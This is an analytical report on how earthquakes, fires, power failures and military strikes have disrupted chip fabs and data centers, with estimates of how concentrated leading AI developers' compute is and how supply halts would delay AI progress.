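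Fabs were also less prepared then. Few manufacturers bolted their machines to the floor, and observers from SEMI, an industry association, found that most clean-room damage was in rooms that did not meet industry guidelines.

TSMC has improved its earthquake defenses since 1999. It anchors its machines, and it installed dampers that reduced the shaking of its buildings by 15% to 20%, Fortune (2024) reported. An earthquake near Tainan in 2016 led it to brace ceilings and put stoppers on storage shelves, according to *$2.2 trillion Nvidia is colliding with Taiwan’s biggest earthquake in 25 years* (Rogelberg, 2024). Tom's Hardware also describes widespread emergency power and clean rooms with double shells to keep out vibration.

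In 2015, TSMC installed an early-warning system that detects the fast, weak waves of an earthquake before the slower, destructive ones arrive. If the epicenter is 100 kilometers away, the system can give a fab roughly ten seconds to stop its most delicate machines. If the earthquake starts ten kilometers beneath the fab, the gap between the waves is only about a second, too short to be of much use.

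The Hualien earthquake of April 2024, with a magnitude above 7, was Taiwan's largest in 25 years. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours, and more than 80% at newer fabs such as Fab 18 in Tainan. The fabs kept their power, and their EUV machines were undamaged. Machines in the areas with the strongest shaking took three days to return to normal. The earthquake lowered TSMC's gross margin for the quarter by about half a percentage point, mainly because of scrapped wafers and materials. Micron, which makes memory in Taiwan, expected to lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's supply.

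But Hualien is on the east coast, and the science parks that felt intensities of up to 5 were Hsinchu, Longtan, Zhunan and Taichung. Tainan, where TSMC makes most of today's AI processors, was not among them. The Yilan earthquake of December 2025 tested Tainan even less. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) reported an intensity of 4 in Hsinchu but only 2 to 3 at TSMC's leading-edge fabs in the south, which kept working. A large memory fab in Taoyuan, in the north, suffered significant damage to its quartz tubes and was expected to need at least three to five days to return to full production.

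### How much did TSMC lose in January 2025?

The magnitude 6.4 earthquake of January 21, 2025 was a better test of the Tainan fabs. Its epicenter was in the hills of Chiayi County, about 30 to 40 kilometers from Fab 18. The Tainan science park felt an intensity of 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*, but its water, electricity and gas supplies kept working, DIGITIMES reported. TrendForce's *Taiwan Earthquake Shows Minimal Impact on Wafer Fabs* (2025) reported no critical damage to equipment at the time, although there was debris inside the furnaces.

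TSMC (2025) announced it had scrapped "a certain number of wafers" but did not say how many. Press estimates ranged from 10,000 to 20,000. For comparison, TSMC shipped an average of 3.488 million wafers a quarter in the first half of 2025. That average comes from subtracting its shipments in the third quarter (4.085 million) and fourth quarter (3.961 million) from its total for the year (15.022 million), which leaves 6.976 million for the first half.

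10,000 ÷ 3,488,000 ≈ 0.3%

20,000 ÷ 3,488,000 ≈ 0.6%

The lost wafers therefore amounted to roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of a quarter's shipments, or 6 to 13 hours of TSMC's total output. The financial loss was of similar scale, at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or 0.6% of the quarter's revenue. That comes to about $8,000 to $16,000 for each of the 10,000 to 20,000 wafers, which is plausible for half-finished wafers at a leading-edge fab, although the loss may also include some repairs.

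These percentages understate the effect on AI companies, because the total includes wafers for cheap, older chips. TSMC doesn't publish a wafer count for its 5- and 3-nanometer generations, which brought in 60% of its wafer revenue in late 2024. If those generations made up 25% of its wafers and all the wafers lost came from them, the earthquake destroyed between 1% and a little over 2% of three months' leading-edge output.

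TSMC made up even that loss. In February the company warned that revenue for the quarter would probably be near the bottom of its forecast of $25.0 billion to $25.8 billion, but in April TSMC (2025) reported $25.53 billion, above the middle of the range.

### Japan's earthquakes

Renesas's Naka plant has been through at least four damaging earthquakes since 2011, so its history gives some idea of how much an earthquake's strength matters. Restoring full capacity took about four days after an earthquake in December 2016, eight days after one in February 2021 and ten days after one in March 2022. The dates for 2016 and 2021 come from Renesas and from Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*.

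The Tohoku earthquake of March 11, 2011 was far more destructive. According to Renesas, it badly damaged an electrical substation near Naka, leaving the factory with very little power even for repairs. The company at first expected to restart in July, but with help from many workers from outside companies, including carmakers, it resumed mass production on one line on June 1 and on the other on June 6. Renesas (2011) expected shipments to return to their old level only at the end of September, including chips from its other factories and from outside manufacturers.

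Inventory initially shielded customers from part of the loss. Renesas estimated that finished chips and chips already in assembly could cover about 70% of Naka orders due by the end of May, Evertiq reported. The same earthquake stopped Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant, in Fukushima prefecture, for more than a month. The plant made around a fifth of the world's silicon wafers at the time, but chipmakers' stocks covered much of the gap. An AI company would have fewer spare chips to draw on today, because buyers are already waiting for nearly every accelerator that TSMC can make.

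In July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, where TSMC opened a fab in 2024. TSMC confirmed the same day that the building was safe, then spent several days checking how the shaking had affected its machines, according to 김 (2026), in *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개*. Production was back to normal on August 3, six days after the earthquake.

Sony, which makes image sensors in the same town, Kikuyo, took longer to recover than TSMC. It began a staged restart on August 4 and expected to return to its previous production level by mid-August, according to Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026). Sony's plant is more than 20 years older than TSMC's, which may explain some of the difference. Sony still recovered much faster than in April 2016, when stronger shaking at the plant kept it from full wafer output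 for more than three months.

Tokyo Electron's plant may have been the one in Kumamoto most closely connected to AI. It builds the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern afterwards, and practically every EUV production line uses them. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026) reported that Tokyo Electron found no major damage at its two local factories and planned to restart them from August 3. A long stoppage there, as at ASML, would mainly have delayed new fabs.

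### Fires

Fires have been less common than earthquakes but have often done more damage to the plants they hit. In September 2013, a fire broke out at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, China, while workers were installing equipment. The factory made about half of the company's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and more than a tenth of the world's supply. An undamaged part restarted within days, but the factory as a whole didn't recover until about January 2014. SK Hynix's revenue fell by 18% from the third quarter of 2013 to the fourth.

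Spot prices for memory, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose by roughly a fifth within days of the fire. Most memory sells under longer contracts, so the average price rose much less at first. The spot price increase is still a warning for AI, because a similar fire at SK Hynix's South Korean plants today could remove a much larger share of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

The fire at Naka in March 2021 came five weeks after the February earthquake. It started when too much current flowed through a plating machine. The fire burned a fairly small part of the clean room but destroyed 23 machines, according to Altium's *Japan's Earthquake Shuts Down Semiconductor Plants* (2022). Smoke spread further. Renesas resumed some production after about four weeks and needed 97 days to return to full capacity, compared with eight days after the earthquake. Car companies were already short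 of chips, so it is hard to say how much of the later price rises came from the fire.

A fire at ASML's plant in Berlin in January 2022 did much less harm. The plant makes components such as the clamps that hold wafers inside lithography machines. ASML lost part of the area where it made clamps for EUV machines, but soon told investors it did not expect a significant effect on its machine shipments that year. It had time to repair the plant and rearrange its work before the missing parts delayed a finished machine.

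A fire normally affects one building, and TSMC spreads its leading-edge production across several. Losing one building at Tainan would be serious for AI supply, but most of the site would keep running.

### Power, water and materials

The Texas freeze of February 2021 did more damage to wafer production than the January 2025 earthquake in Taiwan. As the grid neared collapse, the local utility told Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut down their fabs in Austin. Samsung had enough notice to stop its machines in an orderly way, but still needed about six weeks to return to normal. It estimated that the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers, worth 300 billion to 400 billion won. That number of wafers is between three and a half and seven times the press estimates of TSMC's loss in the earthquake.

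Electricity returned to Austin long before the fabs reached full production. Engineers had to restart supplies of gas and purified water, then clean and test equipment. TSMC recovered much faster from several days without full power in 1999, perhaps because its fabs were simpler then. The Texas example suggests that a blackout of a few days in Taiwan could lead to weeks of lost chip production even without physical damage.

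Taiwan's drought in 2021 was much less disruptive, although it was the island's worst in more than half a century. The government stopped irrigation on more than 70,000 hectares of farmland and ordered factories in some areas to use less water. TSMC brought in water by truck and kept its fabs running. Since then, TSMC has added plants that recycle industrial water and has rehearsed its response to shortages. Farmers lost a growing season, so the government may find it harder to stop irrigation in repeated dry years.

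Hurricane Helene hit the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in September 2024. Two companies there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, supply most of the world's purest quartz. Manufacturers melt silicon for wafers in crucibles made from this quartz. The storm cut roads and power lines, and many observers feared a chip shortage. Both companies resumed production within a few weeks, before crucible and wafer makers used up their stocks. A year-long closure might have caused a shortage.

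The Gulf war of 2026 also put supplies of helium and liquefied natural gas at risk. Qatar produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks, and it has supplied between a quarter and a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. Fabs can recycle some helium and buy more from the United States, and Taiwan can buy gas cargoes elsewhere, but helium and gas both cost more in a shortage. AI chip sales kept growing despite the war, and Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier. Those sales are weak evidence of how close Taiwan came to rationing electricity, or of what a longer interruption would do.

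### Would a direct hit be much worse?

The recent earthquakes are good evidence that TSMC can recover quickly from moderate shaking when the power stays on, but much weaker evidence about how it would recover from severe shaking at a fab.

Kumamoto shows how quickly shaking can weaken with distance. The strongest shaking, in Uki and Hikawa, reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but TSMC's fab felt only an upper 5, according to Monica Chen (2026), in *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*. Uki is roughly 25 kilometers from the fab. Japan calculates intensity with this formula, in which a is a measure of ground acceleration in centimeters per second squared:

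I = 2 × log₁₀(a) + 0.94

Each whole step in I multiplies the acceleration by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. An upper 5 covers values from 5.0 up to 5.5, and a 7 starts at 6.5, so the ground acceleration in the worst-hit places was at least three times that at TSMC's fab. Dampers that reduce shaking by 15% to 20% are useful, but their effect is small compared with that difference.

Damage seems to grow quickly above a seismic intensity of upper 5. The city around the Naka factory felt a lower 6 in 2011, only one step higher, and the factory needed nearly three months to resume mass production. Sony's experience in 2016 was similar. Both plants were older than TSMC's, and Naka also lost its substation, so a modern fab might do considerably better under the same shaking, though nobody has tested this.

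The Kumamoto fab is also a poor stand-in for Tainan, because it makes older generations of chips that don't need EUV machines. TSMC's EUV machines survived the 2024 and 2025 earthquakes, but at intensities of about 5. There is no public example of a large group of these machines going through severe shaking. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometer chips at a second Kumamoto fab from 2028, which would put some leading-edge production in an area that has now had two destructive earthquakes in ten years.

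There are also too few cases to justify much confidence. Earthquakes with an intensity of around 5 at some of TSMC's fabs struck in 1999, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and none caused a long stoppage. If every such earthquake had the same chance p of causing one, the chance that none of the four would is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. So even if all four were fair tests, they could not rule out a chance of about one half. The way TSMC builds its fabs is a better reason to believe that the true chance is much lower, at least for moderate shaking.

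The January 2025 earthquake was close to the magnitude of 6.5 that seismologists use in their 60% forecast for south-western Taiwan, and it struck fairly near Fab 18, yet TSMC was back to normal within a few days. Many earthquakes that would count toward that forecast might therefore do little lasting damage to AI supply. The dangerous ones would be closer, shallower or considerably larger. Because damage depends on distance as well as magnitude, Tom's Hardware's statement that TSMC's buildings can withstand a magnitude 7 earthquake is not very informative without a distance.

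After a direct hit on Tainan, many fabs would also need repairs at once. In 2011 Renesas could concentrate outside help on Naka and move some production to undamaged plants. TSMC would need technicians, quartz parts and lithography spares for several large fabs, in a city that might have broken roads, damaged homes and unreliable power. Its newest fabs elsewhere could take over only a small part of the work.

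The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the loss if Tainan fared about as badly as Naka did in 2011. Suppose Tainan loses 100 days of production to the stoppage and slow restart, a wafer takes 100 days to make, and half of the unfinished wafers are ruined. The loss would be 100 + 0.5 × 100, or 150 days of output. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how ruined wafers could raise the loss from about three months of output to five. If the earthquake also destroyed many EUV machines, the loss could be much greater.

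## What happens to a developer that loses a data center?

A developer that loses a data center usually keeps its models but loses some of the compute it needs to run and improve them. In a power failure, it typically loses minutes or days of work. If fire or water ruins the chips, it may have to do without them for months. The harm depends on how much of the developer's compute was at the site. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 14% of its compute at Abilene, Texas; Anthropic had roughly 39% at New Carlisle, Indiana; and SpaceXAI had roughly 91% at its two sites in Memphis, Tennessee.

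### Power failures

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, part of a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The line shut off, and its automatic switches tried several times to reconnect it. Nearby data centers responded to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in its history and more than a fifth of demand in the local utility's area.

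*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) explains that the data centers' servers kept running throughout, even though their load left the grid. Batteries power the servers for the short time that backup generators need to start. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes and that the data centers returned to it within 30 minutes. The direct effect on AI development was probably close to zero.

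The event is more worrying as a sign of what large data centers can do to the grid. When so much demand disappears at once, power plants produce more than the grid needs, and voltage and frequency rise. If they rise far enough, other equipment disconnects to protect itself and the failure can spread. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts each, so the 2026 event was two and a half times as large. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November PJM and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent separate proposals to the federal regulator. PJM does not expect NERC's rules on how large a voltage disturbance a data center must tolerate until 2027.

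A blackout lasting days would be harder to withstand. Conventional data centers often store enough diesel for a day or two and then depend on deliveries. Some AI sites have much less backup. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had not installed backup generators or batteries for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because the local grid was reliable enough. A blackout there would stop the chips immediately.

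A data center should recover from a blackout much faster than a chip plant because it has no half-finished wafers to lose. Samsung's fab in Austin took about six weeks to recover from the Texas freeze of 2021. Once a data center has power and cooling again, technicians have to replace some failed parts, but most of the chips can be used immediately.

### Damage to the site itself

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Two sites in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The case is useful evidence on repair times because fire, water and power loss also ruin data centers in peacetime,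 though few accidents begin with an explosion.

AWS's recovery forecasts got steadily worse. On March 2, it said recovery at one of the UAE sites was "multiple hours away", according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. By April 30, it expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE operation, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for finishing.

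AWS had planned for the loss of a single site. It divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026), and the remaining zone could not carry the load. In Bahrain, too, the damage reached several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). An ordinary fire would rarely damage several zones, but a large earthquake or flood could, because all the zones in an AWS region lie within 100 kilometers of one another.

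The war probably slowed the repairs, so six months or more is a rather pessimistic guide to an accident in Ohio or Texas. A fire in South Korea is a better guide. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire while workers were moving them at a government data center in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 computer systems, and operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. The government later raised the count of affected systems to 709. It restored the last of them on December 30, after 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

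Restoring government services took those 95 days, and some of the services came back on computers in another city. Better preparation might have made the recovery much shorter. Only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server elsewhere, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Officials also lost 858 terabytes of working files that had no backup.

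AWS's Gulf sites and the Daejeon center were not large AI training sites, so they are weak evidence of how long it would take to refill one with chips. Construction records help a little. Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and permits, lists no working compute at Colossus 2, the newer Memphis site, at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October. That took under eight months, but the company was rushing and already had the chips on order. A developer that lost a building would also have to get replacement chips, which could take longer than the repairs.

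### How often does this happen?

The number of fires and power failures at data centers has doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, which uses a list called the Energy Incident Register. But the number of data centers has also grown, so the risk at each one may have risen much less or not at all. If the number of sites had grown by half, for example, a doubling of incidents would mean a one-third increase per site.

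*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), from the industry research and certification body Uptime Institute, reports that outages per site have fallen for five years in a row, though more slowly recently. About one in ten operators still described their latest outage as serious or severe. The decline and the register's finding could both be right, since many outages come from software or network faults and involve no fire or power failure. The register may also include a larger share of incidents than it used to. Neither source gives the yearly chance that a large AI site loses most of its chips, which would be the most useful figure here.

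Weather exposure is much more common than serious damage. First Street's *79% of Global Data Center Capacity Faces Elevated Climate Risk* (2026) covers flooding, heat, wildfire, wind and drought in 97 data center markets worldwide. The 79% is a share of capacity, but the headline of Hale (2026), *Almost 80% of data centers constructed in natural disaster zones*, restates it as a share of data centers, which is a different measure. Hale's article also puts exposure to long-term heat or drought at 54%. These conditions raise cooling costs and may force a site to slow down on the hottest days, but they seldom destroy it.

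First Street's analysis also leaves out earthquakes, the main natural hazard at Memphis. Insurance claims are better evidence of actual harm. Zurich Insurance told Fortune (2026) that severe weather had become the leading cause of loss among the US data centers it insures, but a loss can be anything from a damaged roof to a ruined building.

### What a checkpoint saves

AI developers are used to interruptions. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the run over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers cope by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can restart. After an interruption, they lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

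A checkpoint has to include more than the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also includes running averages that the training method uses to decide on the next adjustment, and a record of which training data the model has already seen. In a common setup, this comes to 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for a working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. For a model with N parameters:

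checkpoint size ≈ 14 × N bytes

A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters would therefore take up about 14 terabytes. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second could send that to another city in about 19 minutes. The files that South Korean officials lost were about 60 times as large. A developer has little excuse for keeping its only checkpoint in the building where it trains the model, so a disaster there should almost never force it to start a training run over.

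Logs, test results, half-finished code and specially prepared data are easier to lose, because researchers may not copy all of them to another site. Losing a few weeks of experimental results could delay the developer more than losing a few hours of the main run, because someone would have to work out what was missing and repeat the experiments.

A checkpoint does not save the compute on which the run depended. Suppose a run has R days left at full speed, and the developer can replace a fraction r of the lost chips after m days of moving and setting up. If the work lost since the last checkpoint is negligible, the run will finish late by:

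delay = m + R × (1/r − 1)

If 60 days of training remain, the move takes two weeks, and the developer can find only half as many chips as it lost, the delay is 14 + 60 × (2 − 1), or 74 days. If it can replace all the chips, the delay is only the two weeks. It could do so by stopping experiments at its other sites, but that would set back later models.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Serving users is the easiest work to move. A finished model is a set of files, and developers already keep copies at several sites. A user in Europe would hardly notice if an answer came from Oregon, because the model takes much longer to write it than the network takes to deliver it. However, the law prevents some customers from using a distant site. After the strikes in the Gulf, most AWS customers resumed work in other regions, but Christian notes that banks, hospitals and government agencies that had to keep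 data in the country could not.

Experiments are also fairly easy to move, because many of them need only a modest number of chips. A large training run is harder to move because its chips constantly exchange results and need very fast links, so 100,000 chips in one building are more useful for it than 100,000 scattered among twenty. Splitting a run between sites has become easier, though. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin with a dedicated network. A run that spans two sites is more likely to be interrupted, since trouble at either one can stop it, but the developer is much less likely to lose all the chips.

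The developer also needs its training data. Fifty trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) would take up about 200 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 100-gigabit connection could move them in under five hours. Ten petabytes of images and video would take more than nine days. Developers that keep a second copy elsewhere avoid this wait.

Moving a training run to a different type of chip may be harder than moving it to a distant site. Amazon's New Carlisle site uses the company's Trainium chips, and software tuned for Trainium needs further work to run efficiently on Nvidia chips or Google's TPUs. Anthropic uses all three, so it has the experience to move a run between them. But a run started on one may need weeks of adjustment and testing before it works well on another.

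Even with suitable software, the developer needs spare chips. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers draw 60% to 80% of their maximum power on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The developer can use some of that slack, especially at night when fewer people ask questions, but it can't use chips that are under repair. Mike Chapple, an IT professor whom Chan interviewed after the Gulf strikes, warned that losing several data centers could leave too little capacity for all the work.

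A developer that rented replacement chips would be taking them from other users. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. To replace the 470,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, Anthropic would have needed 5% to 8% of all the operating AI compute that the five were not using. Who got compute first would depend on contracts.

### How much does each developer have at one site?

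A developer's exposure to a site is the site's compute divided by the developer's total compute. Both figures should be for the same date, because compute is growing quickly. The best date is the end of December 2025, when Epoch AI has estimates for all five leading developers. The table uses the latest estimate for each site as of that date. Each range comes from dividing the site's compute by the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% range for the developer's total.

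| Developer | Site | Compute at site (H100-equivalents) | Developer's total (90% range) | Share at site (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis | 560,000 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 91% (80–100%) |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | 470,000 | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 39% (27–56%) |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta, shared with Microsoft | 370,000 | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | Up to 21% (17–30%) |
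| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | 250,000 | As above | 14% (11–20%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Temple, Texas | 170,000 | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | Up to 17% (10–28%) |
| Google DeepMind | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | Up to 13% (8–21%) |

"Up to" means the developer may have had only part of the site, while Microsoft (in Atlanta) or other parts of Google and Meta used the rest. So Abilene may have been OpenAI's largest site after all.

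The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how many chips they use. Epoch AI (2026) infers the totals from power capacity, spending and other evidence, and samples many combinations of plausible values. The ranges in the table treat the site figures as exact, so they differ somewhat from the true uncertainty in the shares. Epoch AI also uses its site data to estimate some of the totals, so errors in the two may be linked. The top of SpaceXAI's range is capped at 100% because the low estimate of its total is smaller than the estimate for its two sites. The ordering at the top is still fairly secure, because even SpaceXAI's lowest figure, 80%, is well above Anthropic's highest.

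Anthropic's compute was more concentrated than the 39% figure alone would show. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of another Amazon site, in Madison County, Mississippi, which had about 210,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025. If Anthropic already had all of that capacity in December, the two sites together held about 57% of its compute, with a range of 40% to 81%. The sites are far enough apart that a single storm or earthquake is unlikely to stop both.

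If a developer kept up full service to users, the whole loss would fall on research. A developer that spends a fraction q of its compute on research and loses a fraction x of its total compute would lose x/q of its research compute. With compute split evenly between research and serving users, losing Abilene would have cut OpenAI's research compute by about 29%, and losing New Carlisle would have cut Anthropic's by about 79%. The even split is only an assumption for Anthropic. SpaceXAI could not have kept up full service because it would have lost nearly all its compute.

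New chips would make up for the loss fairly quickly if deliveries continued as planned. Suppose a developer's compute was due to grow 3.3-fold over the next year, the pace at which the world's total has been growing. It would be back at its old level after t years, where:

3.3^t = 1 + x

This gives about six weeks for a loss of 14%, a little over three months for 39% and six and a half months for 91%. The developer would still be behind its plan at that point, because it would have had the lost chips as well as the new ones. The calculation assumes that the developer has somewhere to install the new chips. OpenAI could send them to other sites, but SpaceXAI had been planning to put its new chips in Memphis.

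### How the sites have grown since

On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Abilene had 1.019 million, New Carlisle 818,000, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta 769,000. Over the previous eleven months, Abilene had grown about fourfold and New Carlisle by about three-quarters.

Dividing these numbers by the developers' totals from December 2025 would greatly overstate the shares. Colossus 2 alone now has more than twice as much compute as SpaceXAI used in total then. The error was already noticeable by January 18, 2026, when Prometheus had 410,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 92,000 in October 2025. That is 41% of Meta Superintelligence Labs' December total, but only 31% after adding the 318,000 new H100-equivalents to that total.

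OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Abilene now accounts for roughly 19% of OpenAI's compute if the total also tripled, or 15% if it quadrupled, as it did in 2025. New Carlisle's share of Anthropic's compute has probably fallen, because Anthropic has rented a lot of capacity elsewhere. That share is roughly 34% if Anthropic's total compute has doubled since December 2025, or 23% if it has tripled.

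The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world's total AI compute has grown at the same pace, about 3.3-fold a year, so the largest site's share has stayed about the same. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had 3% to 4% of the AI compute in operation worldwide. Losing any one site would therefore remove only a small share of the world's AI compute, however serious the loss would be for the tenant.

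Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. A fire would normally disable one building, or part of one, so the shares in the table are close to a worst case for fire. They are more realistic for an earthquake or a failure of the buildings' shared power supply.

### Sites that could fail together

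Several of the largest sites are close enough together for one disaster to hit them all. The compute figures here are the latest available. Those for Google's sites, Temple, Mississippi and Colossus 1 are from the first half of 2026.

| Region | Sites | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Main developers | Hazards they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | Colossus 1 and 2 | About 1.76 million | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | Earthquake, loss of power or gas |
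| Central Ohio | Prometheus; Google's New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster sites | About 1.29 million | Meta, Google DeepMind | Grid failure, storms |
| Texas | Abilene and Temple, among 15 large sites | About 1.2 million at these two | OpenAI, Meta | Grid failure, extreme cold or heat |
| Central Mississippi | Madison and Ridgeland | About 380,000 | Anthropic | Storms, grid failure |

Google could lose more compute in a disaster across central Ohio than from the loss of its largest site there. In December 2025 its three sites in the region had about 437,000 H100-equivalents, or 28% of Google DeepMind's compute, with a range of 17% to 43%. As with New Albany alone, this is an upper estimate, because other parts of Google also use the sites. A single tornado would be unlikely to hit all three sites and Prometheus, since tornado paths are usually well under two kilometers wide. A grid failure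 could stop all four, except for whatever they could run on their own generators.

The region served by a single electrical grid is larger still. PJM's grid serves central Ohio and New Carlisle as well as Northern Virginia. Prometheus, New Carlisle and Google's three Ohio sites together have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, so a collapse of the whole grid could interrupt work at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on the same day. The July 2026 event was far smaller. Even in the August 2003 blackout, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them had power back within about two days. A repeat would disrupt work briefly but barely change the AI race, unless it also damaged equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers.

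Texas has its own grid with few connections to its neighbours, so it can import little power in an emergency. A freeze like the one in 2021 could shut down many data centers there for several days. Because freezes are forecast in advance, developers would have time to save their work and move some of it to other states.

Memphis is the group of data centers that a single disaster seems most likely to put out of service for a long time. It is close to the southern end of the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced a series of very large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of a repeat at 7% to 10% over 50 years, and the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more at 25% to 40%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.2% a year for a repeat and 0.6% to 1% for magnitude 6 or more. The chance of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in south-western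 Taiwan is considerably higher, at 3% a year.

A moderate earthquake would probably do less harm to a data center than to a fab, because servers do not need alignment to within a few nanometers. Racks can still fall over, and broken cooling pipes can flood the machines. The power supply, gas pipelines and roads may take longer to repair than the building. Around Memphis, the deep, soft river sediments can amplify shaking and lose their strength when wet. No large AI data center is known to have gone through severe shaking, so any estimate of the damage is mostly guesswork.

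An earthquake at Memphis in December 2025 would have crippled SpaceXAI and done little direct harm to the other leading developers. Anthropic now shares the risk because it rents Colossus 1 and uses part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has 280,000 H100-equivalents, which is 24% of Anthropic's December 2025 total, or 8% if that total has since tripled. After such an earthquake, Anthropic would still have New Carlisle and its Mississippi sites, which are hundreds of kilometers away. Epoch AI's dated list of large data centers includes no comparable SpaceXAI site outside Memphis.

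## How much would a break in chip supply slow the frontier?

A week without new AI chips would barely matter. Six months without any would leave the world with about 63% of the AI compute it would otherwise have had, and would probably set the frontier back by three to six months. Losing most of Taiwan's leading-edge output for three years could set the frontier back by nine months to two and a half years. These estimates come from a simple model of how the installed stock of AI chips grows. The largest uncertainty is whether researchers can keep improving their algorithms when they have fewer chips to test them on.

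### A model of the installed stock

Suppose the installed stock doubles every T months. If new supply stops completely for h months, the stock at the end of the halt is this share of what it would have been:

share of trend = 1 / 2^(h/T)

The result depends heavily on T. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year means doubling every seven months, but growth now looks slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That figure describes new supply, but if new supply keeps growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. In November, Epoch AI put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, or a doubling in just under nine months. So T = 9 is the best current value. It may be a little low, since Epoch AI sees some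 signs of a further slowdown, though they could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived.

What happens after the halt depends on how production resumes. Chipmakers might keep expanding elsewhere in the meantime, so that output returns to the level it would have reached anyway. The world never gets back the chips it failed to make, but later deliveries are so much larger that the missing ones matter less and less. The delay, t months after the halt began, is:

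delay = T × log₂[ 2^(t/T) / (2^(t/T) − 2^(h/T) + 1) ]

Here 2^(t/T) is the stock on its old trend, as a multiple of the stock when the halt began, and 2^(h/T) − 1 is the amount the halt removed. If expansion stops as well, growth resumes from a lower base and the delay stays at h months. For a six-month halt, the results are:

| | T = 7 months | T = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of the halt, as a share of trend | 55% | 63% |
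| Delay one year after the halt began, if output returns to its old path | 2.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Delay two years after the halt began, if output returns to its old path | 0.8 months | 1.3 months |
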